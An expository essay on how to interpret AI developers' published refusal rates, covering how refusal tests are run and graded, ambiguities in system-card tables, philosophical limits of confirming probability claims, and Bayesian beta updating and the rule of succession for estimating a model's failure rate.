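# How many tests support a claimed AI refusal rate: Bayesian updating, sample size and the limits of certainty

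## What a claimed refusal rate says

Companies that build large language models train them to turn down some requests: a recipe for a nerve agent, say, or a script for defrauding pensioners. Before releasing a model, a company usually tests how reliably it does this and publishes the result as a percentage, often in a long technical report called a system card. Figures above 99 percent are common. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported one about Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic. A new classifier, which is a filter that screens what passes through the model, blocks a particular jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". (A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse.)

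Such a figure comes out of a test, and what it means depends on how somebody built and ran that test.

### How a refusal test runs

The tester first assembles a set of prompts to send to the model. In a refusal test, these are requests the model should refuse. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test about elections with 300 harmful requests, modeled on patterns in real use, and 300 legitimate ones. Another test has 61 harmful coding requests, such as requests to write malware.

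Then the tester sends the prompts to the model and collects the responses. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and help with the same prompt the next time. Testers therefore sometimes send each prompt several times. Anthropic ran each of the 61 coding prompts ten times, for a total of 610 responses. The settings also matter, most importantly the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

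Next, a grader decides whether each response gave the harmful help. The grader can be a person, but with thousands of responses to read, developers often use another language model with written criteria. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, for instance, a second Claude model grades the answers. The last step is to count the grades.

A *trial* is one request to the model and its graded response. A *failure* is a trial in which the model gives harmful help it should have withheld. The *observed rate* is the share of failures, or of refusals, in a test. The *failure rate*, written θ (theta), is the unknown long-run share of failures among requests of a stated kind. The observed rate and θ can differ by chance alone, just as a fair coin, whose long-run rate of heads is 50 percent, can land heads 53 times in 100 tosses.

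Developers also count two different kinds of success. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declined. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, refused 84.3 percent of the harmful coding requests. The *harmless response rate* is broader because it counts every response that did not give the requested harmful help. If a user asks for a starvation diet and the model explains the dangers and suggests seeing a doctor, the response is harmless even though the model did not flatly refuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports a broader measure of this kind called "not_unsafe", the share of responses in which an automated grader found nothing that OpenAI's content policies disallow. The score runs from 0 to 1, so 0.99 means 99 percent.

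A model could get a perfect score on either measure by refusing everything, so developers usually also publish an over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that the model declined.

### A published example

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains a typical table of harmless response rates. Both names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic has since released a successor, presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each trial in the test is "single-turn", meaning one message and one response. The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic publishes the harmless rates, and the failure columns below are 100 percent minus those rates.

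| Model | Harmless, API (no system prompt) | Failures, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Failures, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 5.33% | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 3.66% | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15%) | 3.33% | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 3.06% | 99.54% (± 0.07%) | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20%) | 2.91% | not available there | not available there |

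On the API, which other developers use to build the model into their own products, Fable 5.1's observed failure rate is 5.33 percent, or about one response in 19. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt with safety instructions applies, the rate is 0.47 percent, or about one in 213. Both rates are for the same model weights, so "the refusal rate of Fable 5.1" has no definite meaning unless the setting is named.

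Both columns describe the model without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as probes that monitor conversations in real time. Anthropic also chose strict grading, which it calls "deliberately conservative", to see more kinds of possible failure. In one scenario the model declined to name the injection dose the user asked for, but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Responses like this often discouraged drug use, but the evaluation still flagged them for the procedural detail. A grader who looked only for an explicit refusal could have passed them, and a more lenient standard would have produced a higher percentage from the same responses.

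### Four readings of "99 percent"

Suppose Anthropic shortened the claude.ai result to "Fable 5.1 responds harmlessly to 99 percent of harmful requests". That sentence could mean at least four things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

A claimed refusal rate could simply report the result of one test, in which the grader passed about 99 percent of the responses to a particular set of prompts. Counting or grading errors could make that report false, but the model's later behavior could not, because the report covers only past responses.

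The claim could also be an estimate of θ, meaning that if Anthropic kept drawing prompts of the same kind and sampling responses, the share of harmless ones would settle around 99 percent. The observed rate is a natural best guess for that long-run share. But the estimate could be too high or too low, so giving it does not guarantee that θ is at least 99 percent.

Many readers will take a claimed refusal rate of 99 percent to mean "at least 99 percent". From here on, "a 99 percent claim" will mean this bound, which puts the failure rate θ at 0.01 or less. The bound is a much stronger statement than an estimate of 99 percent. If the best estimate of θ is exactly 0.01, the true value could easily be 0.012, which would make the bound false. The phrase that Poireault quotes, "in over 99% of cases", is worded as a bound, but it could equally be a rounded observed rate from a test that came out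 at 99.3 percent.

The fourth possibility is a forecast that the model will give harmful help with no more than one in a hundred of the harmful requests people send to claude.ai next month. This is what a regulator or a worried parent most wants to know, but the test is the least direct evidence for it, because the forecast also requires an assumption about people. Real users choose their own topics, rephrase and try again, and some set out to break the safeguards.

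Two other results in the same card show how much a percentage can change with the kind of trial. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, sent through the API, Anthropic measured a harmless response rate of 99.30 percent for Fable 5.1. In longer conversations on the same subject, with another model playing the user, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in only 60 percent (± 14 percent). The second figure could not have been predicted from the first, though the two are not strictly comparable. The conversations have their own grading rubric, and an inappropriate response need not be harmful help.

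The other result comes from the security company Gray Swan, which tested Fable 5.1 using an automated attacker with 100 harmful queries and 100 "dual-use" ones, meaning queries with both legitimate and harmful applications. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and failed on the other 198, or 99 percent. This rate doesn't measure the same thing as the 99 percent in the table, because here an automated adversary was trying to extract the answers and half of the queries were not plainly harmful.

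### What the table leaves open

The figures in the table support only one of these readings, the observed rate. To conclude anything more, a reader needs to know how many trials there were, what "±" stands for, and where the prompts came from.

An observed percentage is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. One failure in 100 trials and 100 failures in 10,000 trials both give an observed harmless response rate of 99 percent, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which test was run. Suppose the true failure rate θ is 0.03, three times what a 99 percent claim allows. A test of 100 independent trials would still show one failure or none about one time in five, but a test of 10,000 would practically never show 100 or fewer. The small test therefore leaves a 3 percent failure rate quite plausible, while the large one all but rules it out.

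The table does not give the number of trials. Under certain assumptions, one could calculate it from the figure after the "±", but the table does not say what that figure measures. It could be a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an observed rate away from θ. It could also be a 95 percent margin, which is about twice as wide, or the spread between repeated runs of the whole test.

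Whether the ± figure is a standard error or a 95 percent margin makes little difference to the headline result. Even if 0.08 is a standard error, doubling it leaves Fable 5.1 on claude.ai well above 99 percent. The distinction does matter for Claude Opus 5, which scored 99.28 percent (± 0.20 percent) on suicide and self-harm requests through the API. If 0.20 is a 95 percent margin, the range is 99.08 to 99.48 percent, which supports a claim of "at least 99 percent". If it is a standard error, the 95 percent range starts at about 98.9 percent and no longer supports that claim.

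The margins on the harmless response rates for the API are also odd. When trials are independent, the chance variation in a simple count depends only on the rate and the number of trials. With equal numbers of trials, the margin for Fable 5.1 (94.67 percent) should be about 1.2 times the margin for Opus 5 (96.34 percent), but it is about four and a half times as large. Either the two models had very different numbers of trials, or "±" measures something other than the variation in a simple count. The published figures fit both explanations. When a model had no failures, as with Opus 5 on single-turn child safety requests, the card lists "100%" with no margin.

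Anthropic describes the prompts by policy area and language, and as harmful or in clear violation of its usage policy. It refers readers to the earlier card for Opus 5 for most of the method. The description alongside the table does not include who wrote the prompts or how many fall in each area. The number in each area matters because the overall rate is an average over the areas, weighted by their prompt counts. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from one area, illegal substances. The same model would probably have had a lower overall rate on a set with more drug prompts and fewer on topics it handles almost perfectly.

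Some of Anthropic's other tests are easier to interpret because Anthropic reports how many prompts they used. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that the election test has 300 violating prompts, based on patterns from real use. Fable 5 scored 99.33 percent on that test through the API, which is two failures in 300 if each prompt ran once. Anthropic also reports that the coding test ran 61 violating prompts ten times each, so its 610 trials contain only 61 different requests.

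This report uses three terms from probability theory to draw conclusions about θ from counts like these. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible values of θ before taking the test results into account. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities for those values afterward. An upper *bound* is the highest failure rate that the results do not exclude at a stated level, usually 95 percent. A test supports a 99 percent claim at that level only if its upper bound is 0.01 or lower.

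## Why no finite test proves or refutes a rate

A test can support a claimed 99 percent refusal rate at the 95 percent level, or with more trials at the 99.9 percent level, but no number of trials can prove the claim, and a bad result cannot strictly disprove it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel explained why in writings from 1945 to 1966. His examples are ravens, dice, penicillin and radon, but the argument also applies to refusal rates because it depends only on the logical form of the claim.

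### "Never" and "one time in a hundred"

The claim that a model never gives harmful help contains no number, and testing can refute it but not prove it. Hempel (1945) observed in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* that no finite amount of evidence can conclusively verify a general law, because a law covers infinitely many potential instances, many of them in the future. Even after a million harmless responses, the next could be harmful, and a single harmful response would refute the claim.

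Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* sorts claims by whether they involve "all", "some" or both. A claim about one particular response involves neither, and reading the response settles it. Unlike a "never" claim, "Some prompt gets this model to explain how to make a nerve agent" can be verified by one successful prompt but not refuted by any finite search, so failing to find a jailbreak does not show that none exists. Claims that need both words can usually be neither verified nor refuted. Hempel's example is that every substance is soluble in some solvent. A substance that resists 500 solvents may still dissolve in the 501st, and even if every substance tested so far has dissolved in something, the next one may not.

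No finite number of observations can prove or refute a claim about a long-run failure rate, just as none can prove or refute the claim that every substance has a solvent. If the long-run share of failures is 0.01, then for every margin around 0.01, however narrow, there is some number of trials after which the observed rate stays permanently within that margin. A much higher observed rate doesn't contradict this, since the required number of trials may be larger than the number run so far. Hempel noted in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that a statement about the limit of a frequency has no deductive implications for the frequency in any finite set of trials.

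Suppose that the failure rate θ is exactly 0.01, that trials are independent, and that a tester counts 30 failures in 100 trials. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways to place 30 failures among 100 trials, and each has probability 0.01³⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰, so the probability of exactly 30 failures is about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁵. The tester would reasonably stop believing that θ is 0.01, but the result does not contradict it, because every trial had some chance of failing and so any 30 of them could have failed.

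A result that fits the claim well doesn't prove it either. The chance of exactly one failure in 100 trials is 37 percent if θ is 0.01, 27 percent if θ is 0.02, and 30 percent if θ is 0.005. A 99 percent claim sets a bound, "θ is at most 0.01", and every possible count is logically compatible with both that bound and its denial.

Even a developer who claims a failure rate of zero has not promised that the model will never fail. Broad (1944), in *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)*, distinguished the statement that 100 percent of an endless sequence has some property from the statement that every member has it, and Hempel drew the same distinction for a probability of 1. A model that failed on trials 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would never stop failing, but the share of trials it failed would approach zero.

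One failure refutes "never" only if it really was a failure. Hempel distinguished between whether a report is logically incompatible with a hypothesis and whether scientists accept the report, which they may later withdraw. In a refusal test, the report comes from a grader, who may be strict or lenient. A tester who finds one flagged response among 10,000 can give up the claim or question the grade.

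### What a rate is about

A claim that θ is 99 percent describes how often the model would refuse in a long series of tests, rather than the rate observed so far. Hempel explained this feature of probability statements in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962). Suppose a regular tetrahedron has its faces marked I to IV. We could maintain that its probability of landing on III is 1/4 even if somebody tossed it only a few times, or destroyed it before anybody had tossed it at all. The statement attributes a disposition to the tetrahedron, which concerns what would happen in a long series of tosses, whether or not the series takes place.

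The same is true of a model that a company withdraws after 40 harmful requests. No number of failures in 40 trials would give a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, but θ could still have been 0.01.

Whether a published percentage can be proved or refuted therefore depends on how it is read. A recount can settle a report on a past test. A forecast for next month also covers a finite set of responses, so someone could in principle grade them all at the end of the month and find the forecast true or false. Only the claim about the long-run rate can be neither proved nor refuted. But a developer needs that claim to make the forecast, because nobody can grade next month's responses today.

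"The model never fails" and "the model fails one time in a hundred" make different claims, but the evidence for either can be strong or weak. People often argue that because "never" also rests on finite evidence, it is really only a claim of probability. Hempel called this a confusion between what a statement claims and how well the evidence supports it.

People can easily confuse confidence in a claimed refusal rate with the rate itself, because both can be the same number. Someone may be 99 percent confident that a model responds harmlessly 99 percent of the time. The first figure measures support for the claim, and the second is part of the claim. A claim of a higher failure rate can have stronger support than a claim of a lower one. For example, 300 failures in 10,000 trials strongly support the claim that θ is near 3 percent, while five trials without a failure give very weak support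 to the claim that θ is below 1 percent.

Hempel used the term *statistical probability* for the rate, which relates two kinds of event, such as harmful requests and failures. He used *inductive* or *logical probability* for the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The same hypothesis can be nearly certain on one body of evidence and doubtful on another. Hempel therefore adopted the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *requirement of total evidence*, under which anyone deciding how far to rely on a hypothesis must use all the relevant evidence available. A developer with one reassuring test and one alarming test must use both to work out how well its claim is supported.

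### How improbable is too improbable?

In practice, scientists do accept and reject statements of probability. They can do so because of a link between probabilities and expected results, which Hempel took from the statistician Harald Cramér. Saying that an outcome has probability *r* means that its relative frequency in a long series of tries is practically certain to be close to *r*. An outcome with a tiny probability is practically certain not to occur in a single try.

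A tester can treat a whole test as a single observation. If the failure rate θ is 0.01, a test of 10,000 independent trials will produce between 80 and 120 failures about 96 percent of the time, and it is practically certain not to produce 300. If it does produce 300, the tester has a very good reason to reject the hypothesis that θ is 0.01. But "practically certain" is vague, and as Hempel pointed out, it expresses an inductive connection that falls outside the mathematical theory of probability.

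In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Hempel concluded that scientists need a convention for how far an observed frequency may stray from the stated probability before they reject the hypothesis, and how close it must come before they accept it. They choose how strict to be, depending partly on how serious a mistake would be. In his 1945 study, Hempel described scientists as accepting hypotheses "until further notice", meaning that they would give them up if unfavorable evidence appeared.

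Karl Popper had run into the same problem earlier, and it was more awkward for him, because he held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable. Statements of probability are not strictly falsifiable, and physics is full of them. His way out was a methodological decision to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. That leaves the question of where high improbability begins. For a test of 100 trials, three common cutoffs give three different answers:

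| A result is too improbable if its probability is below | Reject "θ is at most 0.01" from | Probability of that many failures or more, if θ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4 failures | 1.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 failures | 0.34 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 6 failures | 0.05 percent |

Four failures in 100 therefore refute the claim under the first convention but not under the other two. Neither the data nor the mathematics determines which convention to use.

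Passing such a test is also weak grounds for accepting the claim. With the 5 percent cutoff, a model with a failure rate of 0.03 still passes about 65 percent of the time, so Hempel's convention needs a separate standard for acceptance.

The statistician Ronald Fisher did much to popularize the 5 percent cutoff. He reasoned that when a very improbable result turns up, either a rare chance has occurred or the hypothesis is false. But improbability alone is not enough to reject a hypothesis. In 10,000 trials with θ at 0.01, the most probable count is 100 failures, and even that has a probability of only 4 percent. A rule that rejected the hypothesis whenever the exact count had a probability below 5 percent would reject it after any result, even an observed rate of exactly 1 percent.

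Fisher's tests avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed, as in the last column of the table. But someone still has to define "extreme". The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a more explicit falsifying rule in 1971. Roughly, the results that lead to rejection must be improbable together, and each must also be much less probable than the most probable result. Under this rule, 100 failures in 10,000 cannot count against a rate of 0.01, but 150 can.

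The rule still has a gap, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman had found in tests of Fisher's kind and which Michael Redhead pressed against Gillies in 1974. The same data can be summarized in more than one way, and each summary brings its own rule. Consider two rules for a test of 100 trials:

- Reject the claim if there are four or more failures. If θ is 0.01 and the trials are independent, this happens 1.8 percent of the time.
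- Reject the claim if two failures occur back to back. Under the same assumptions, this happens about 1 percent of the time.

Both rules reject the claim only when the result is improbable, both in absolute terms and compared with the most probable result. If trials 41 and 42 fail and all the others pass, the first rule keeps the claim and the second rejects it. If there are five scattered failures instead, the first rule rejects the claim and the second keeps it.

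Requiring testers to choose their rule before they see the data would stop them from picking whichever rule gives the verdict they want, but it would not tell them which rule to choose. Neyman and Egon Pearson's answer was that a test needs a rival hypothesis. Counting failures is the better rule if the worry is that θ is higher than 0.01, while looking for neighboring failures makes more sense if the worry is that failures come in bursts.

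I think Neyman was right about this, and the 30 failures in 100 trials show why. That result is strong evidence against a rate of 0.01 more because another rate explains it much better than because it is so improbable at 0.01. If θ is 0.3, the probability of exactly 30 failures is about 8.7 percent, which is about 6 × 10³³ times the probability if θ is 0.01.

### Carnap's thermometer

A rate is still a legitimate quantity even though no finite test can prove or refute it. Hempel reports that Carnap regarded the probability of rolling an ace with a given die as a physical characteristic of the die. The observed frequency of aces is a symptom of that characteristic, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a symptom of temperature. No reading proves that a bath is at exactly 37 degrees, since a reading of 37.0 is compatible with a true temperature of 36.98 or, if the thermometer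 is broken, 20. People still measure temperatures and rely on the results. On this view, an observed failure rate of 0.47 percent is a measurement of θ.

Measuring a rate has one advantage over measuring a temperature, because when trials are independent, the tester can use probability theory to calculate how much readings will scatter. A hundred times as many trials cut the typical scatter to a tenth. But an engineer can check a thermometer against melting ice, while a tester can check an estimate of θ only against more trials. Probability theory also shows only that large errors are improbable, so it explains the measurement of one probability by appeal to another. Carnap's comparison answers the complaint that nobody can measure a rate exactly, but not Popper's question about where to draw the line.

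### Confirming a rate

Evidence can support a rate without proving it. In a 1945 study, Hempel tried to define what it means for evidence to support a hypothesis. He distinguished whether evidence confirms a hypothesis at all from how strongly it does so. He considered the first question more basic and worked on that.

Hempel's *satisfaction criterion* is roughly that a report confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true among the objects the report mentions. Suppose a report mentions a black raven and two things that are not ravens. Among those three objects, all ravens are black, so the report confirms that all ravens are black. By the same standard, 100 harmless responses confirm that the model never fails, but so does one, and the criterion doesn't count 100 as better evidence than one.

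The criterion does not work for rates. Hempel defined it only for a simple formal language that can express "all", "some" and "not" but has no numbers or proportions. Suppose we extended it so that a test confirms "θ is at most 0.01" whenever at most 1% of its trials are failures. Then a single trial without a failure would confirm the claim, and two failures in 100 would count against it. One failure in 100 and 100 failures in 10,000 would confirm it equally.

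A deeper problem comes from another of Hempel's conditions, that consistent evidence never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Hempel himself saw the objection that a finite set of measurements can fit several incompatible curves. The same thing happens all the time with rates. One failure in 100 trials fits θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.012 almost equally well, and it supports both over θ = 0.3.

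Bayesian confirmation drops that condition and requires only that the evidence raise the hypothesis's probability, making the posterior higher than the prior. This works for rates because each value of θ gives every possible count a definite probability, and Bayes's theorem uses those probabilities to update the probability of each value. The same evidence can raise the probabilities of several incompatible values by different amounts while lowering those of others.

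Hempel's logical point also holds here. When θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, no count has zero probability. So if someone's prior gives some probability to rates above and below 0.01, no finite test will move their probability for the 99 percent claim to 0 or 1.

"Confirmed" can also mean that a hypothesis has a high probability, say above 0.5, rather than that its probability has risen. Suppose a buyer gives a claimed 99 percent refusal rate a 5 percent chance of being true, and a clean test raises that to 12 percent. The test confirmed the claim in the sense of making it more probable, but the buyer should still think it is probably false. Another buyer might start at 98 percent and drop to 95 after a slightly disappointing test, which counts against the claim but leaves it very probable.

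John Earman and Wesley Salmon point out in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* that Hempel cannot have meant high probability by "confirmation". He wanted one black raven to confirm that all ravens are black, and one bird would surely not raise the probability of that hypothesis to 0.5. But they also note that his formal conditions work better if confirmation does mean high probability. One condition is that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. High probability meets this condition because a consequence is always at least as probable as the hypothesis it follows from. Raised probability doesn't meet it, because evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of all its consequences.

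Suppose a developer claims that its model's failure rate is at most 0.01 in each of English and Hindi, and a reader thinks the two rates are unrelated. The developer tests only in English and finds no failures in a large number of trials. This raises the reader's probability that the whole claim is true, because the English half is now more probable. So the developer can truthfully say that the test confirmed the claim about both languages, even though the reader's probability for the Hindi half has not changed.

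## How each test result changes the probability of the claim

Bayes's theorem can be used to calculate how much a test changes a claim's probability, one trial at a time. The arithmetic is simplest when only two failure rates are possible. Suppose a buyer is sure that a model refuses either 99 percent or 95 percent of harmful requests, so the failure rate θ is 0.01 or 0.05, and thinks the two are equally probable. "Refusal" here means any trial that is not a failure, including one in which the model gives a harmless answer without explicitly declining.

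### Two possible rates

In its basic form, the theorem states that the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The awkward part is P(E), the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis, which is often hard to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a way around it: write the theorem once for each of two hypotheses and divide one by the other, so that P(E) cancels. That leaves the odds form:

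posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds are the probability that θ is 0.01 divided by the probability that it is 0.05. The buyer starts at even odds, or 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if θ is 0.01, divided by its probability if θ is 0.05. It is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, for a refusal and 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, for a failure.

If the trials are independent once θ is fixed, the ratios multiply, so the buyer gets the same answer by updating after each response or after all of them.

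| Results so far | Odds for 99 percent over 95 percent | Probability of 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1 refusal | 1.04 | 51.0% |
| 72 refusals | 19.5 | 95.1% |
| 72 refusals, 1 failure | 3.9 | 79.6% |
| 111 refusals, 1 failure | 19.5 | 95.1% |
| 97 refusals, 3 failures | 0.44 | 30.4% |
| 95 refusals, 5 failures | 0.016 | 1.6% |

It takes 72 refusals in a row to raise the odds above 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. One failure then cancels the effect of about 39 refusals. This is because a refusal is very probable under both hypotheses, so it hardly helps distinguish them, while a failure is five times as probable under one as under the other.

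A single refusal is much weaker evidence than a positive COVID-19 home test. The encyclopedia describes a test that detects 94 percent of infections and gives a false positive in 2 percent of people who have symptoms but not COVID-19. One positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.94/0.02, or 47. The buyer would need 94 refusals in a row to multiply the odds of the claim by as much.

The final odds also depend on the starting odds. A buyer who started at 9 to 1 against the 99 percent hypothesis would reach only about 2 to 1 in favor after the same 72 refusals.

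Limiting θ to two values can also be badly misleading. Suppose the model fails 20 times in 1,000 trials. The observed failure rate is 2 percent, double what a 99 percent claim allows, yet the odds are about 3,700 to 1 *in favor* of 99 percent over 95 percent, because 20 failures in 1,000 are much less probable if θ is 0.05 than if it is 0.01. But the result is about 50 times as probable at θ = 0.02 as at θ = 0.01, and the buyer did not include 0.02 as a possible value. Posterior odds compare only the hypotheses included, so the favored one can still explain the data poorly.

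### Any rate from 0 to 1

The solution is to let θ take any value from 0 to 1. The prior is then a curve over that range, and the probability that θ lies between two values is the area under the curve between them. A flat curve, called the uniform prior, gives intervals of equal length the same probability, so θ has a 1 percent chance of being at most 0.01 and the same chance of being between 0.50 and 0.51.

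Updating the curve means multiplying its height at each value of θ by the probability of the result at that value, then rescaling so that the total area is 1 again. The multiplier is θ for a failure, which shifts the curve toward higher failure rates, and 1 − θ for a refusal, which shifts it toward lower ones.

One family of curves makes this very easy. The *beta distribution* Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to

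θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

where a and b are positive numbers. Multiplying by θ raises the first exponent by one, and multiplying by 1 − θ raises the second by one. The result is another beta distribution, so the whole update is addition:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + failures, b + refusals)

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), since both exponents are zero. It gives the 99 percent claim, read as "θ is at most 0.01", a probability of 1 percent. After 300 refusals and no failures, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 301). The claim's probability is now the area under the curve to the left of 0.01, which is 1 − 0.99³⁰¹, or about 95.1 percent.

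If one of the 300 trials fails, the posterior is Beta(2, 300) and the area is

1 − 0.99³⁰¹ − 301 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁰⁰

which is 80.4 percent. A spreadsheet will do these sums. Typing =BETA.DIST(0.01, 2, 300, TRUE) into a cell returns 0.804.

The same rule applies to the election test from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, in which Fable 5 apparently failed on two of 300 harmful requests. A uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(3, 299) for the failure rate θ. The probability that θ is at most 0.01 is therefore only 58 percent, even though the observed success rate of 99.33 percent is above 99 percent.

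Allowing every value of the failure rate θ also gives a sensible result for the 20 failures in 1,000 tests. The two-hypothesis calculation favored a 99 percent refusal rate by thousands to one, but the probability that θ is at most 0.01 is now well under 1 percent.

A refusal no longer has a fixed effect on the odds of the claim. Starting from the uniform prior, the first refusal doubles them, while the 301st in a row raises them by only about 1 percent. At the start, most of the values of θ that contradict the claim are far above 0.01, such as 0.4 or 0.8, and even one refusal counts heavily against those. After 300 refusals, the values above 0.01 that still have any appreciable probability average about 0.013, and they make the next refusal almost as likely as the claim does. A failure on trial 301, by contrast, would cut the odds to about a fifth of their previous value.

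This method also gives a sensible answer when a model passes every trial. The usual standard error of an observed rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 0 or 1, so three refusals in three trials would imply with no uncertainty that the model always refuses. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize the use of such error bars for small tests of language models. They simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. At 100 trials, the usual "95 percent" intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the beta posterior with a uniform prior performed well, as did a non-Bayesian alternative, the Wilson interval. The main simulation somewhat favored the beta method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. However the true rates are drawn,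 the usual standard error is still zero when the observed rate is 100 percent.

Because updating just adds counts, it doesn't matter how a tester divides up the work. Three batches of 100 refusals take Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 101), then Beta(1, 201), then Beta(1, 301), exactly as one batch of 300 would. A tester may also look at the results so far before deciding what to run next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) build a testing method on this in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, and point out that the posterior remains valid under such choices, whereas the frequentist intervals they compare it with assume the number of trials was fixed in advance. The tester still has to count every trial, because leaving out a bad batch changes the posterior.

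### The next request and the long run

A posterior over θ also gives a probability that the next request will fail. In the two-hypothesis case after 72 refusals, there is a 95.1 percent chance that θ is 0.01 and a 4.9 percent chance that it is 0.05. Weighting each rate by its probability gives 0.951 × 0.01 + 0.049 × 0.05, or about 1.2 percent.

When θ can take any value, the weighted average is the mean of the posterior curve, which for Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Starting from the uniform prior, the chance that the next request fails is therefore

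(failures + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of trials so far. This is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe it as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of induction after Bayes's own.

Laplace (1902, translated from the 1814 original) applied the rule to the sunrise in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, each with a sunrise, and concluded that the odds of another tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1. People have mocked this ever since, usually leaving out his next sentence, where he wrote that the number is far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule is for someone whose only evidence is the count. An engineer who knows how a model's safeguards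 work has further evidence, and under Carnap's requirement of total evidence she must use it.

After 99 refusals in 99 trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/101, just under 1 percent, that the model will fail to refuse the next request. The 99 percent claim is still uncertain, because the posterior for the failure rate θ is Beta(1, 100), and the probability that θ is at most 0.01 is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

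Both numbers are right. The prediction for the next request is an average over all the values θ might have, while the probability of the claim is the share of the curve's area on one side of 0.01. Half of the area lies below 0.007, but a long tail to the right leaves a 13 percent chance that θ is above 0.02. The low values offset the tail enough to keep the average just under 0.01, even though more than a third of the probability lies above 0.01.

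| Test | Chance that the next request fails | Probability that θ is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 trials, no failures | 0.99% | 63.4% |
| 300 trials, no failures | 0.33% | 95.1% |
| 300 trials, 1 failure | 0.66% | 80.4% |
| 300 trials, 2 failures | 0.99% | 58.0% |
| 300 trials, 3 failures | 1.32% | 35.5% |

Someone betting on a single response needs only the middle column, but a developer who publishes "at least 99 percent" is making the claim in the last column. If 3 of 300 tests fail, the observed rate is exactly 99 percent, yet that claim is more likely false than true.

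A model that will probably refuse the next request may still be unlikely to refuse every request after it. Zabell (1989) shows in *The Rule of Succession* that if the first n trials are all refusals, the probability that every trial up to trial N will be a refusal is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 300 refusals, the chance that the next 300 requests are also refused is 301/601, or about 50 percent. As N grows, this probability shrinks toward zero, so with a uniform prior, no number of refusals supports the claim that "this model never fails".

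The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* recounts the economist John Maynard Keynes's objection that the rule contradicts itself. The rule treats the probability of an event as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, yet before any observations it puts that probability at exactly 1/2. Carnap's distinction between statistical and inductive probability, which Hempel also used, answers most of this objection. The unknown quantity is the statistical probability θ, and 1/2 is the inductive probability of a failure on the first trial, averaged over the possible values of θ. Keynes's example still shows that the uniform prior is a strange choice for a model that a company has trained to refuse, because it implies an expected success rate of 1/2 for harmful requests before any testing. A more realistic prior would change the figures above, especially for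 small tests.

### When counting is enough

The beta update uses only two totals, the number of trials that passed and the number that failed. It ignores which trials failed, when, and what the requests were about. This is reasonable only if the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that the person updating gives the same probability to every ordering of the same results.

Take three trials with one failure. The rule of succession gives the probability of each result in light of the earlier ones, and multiplying along the sequence gives the probability of the whole:

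- Failure first: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- Failure second: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- Failure third: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

All three orders are equally probable, so anyone who uses the rule is already treating the trials as exchangeable.

Exchangeable trials need not be independent. In the last line, two refusals lower the probability of a failure from 1/2 to 1/4. If the trials were fully independent, the tester could learn nothing about the third result from the first two, and testing would be pointless. The trials are independent only once θ is fixed, so while θ is unknown, each result is evidence about θ and therefore about the other results.

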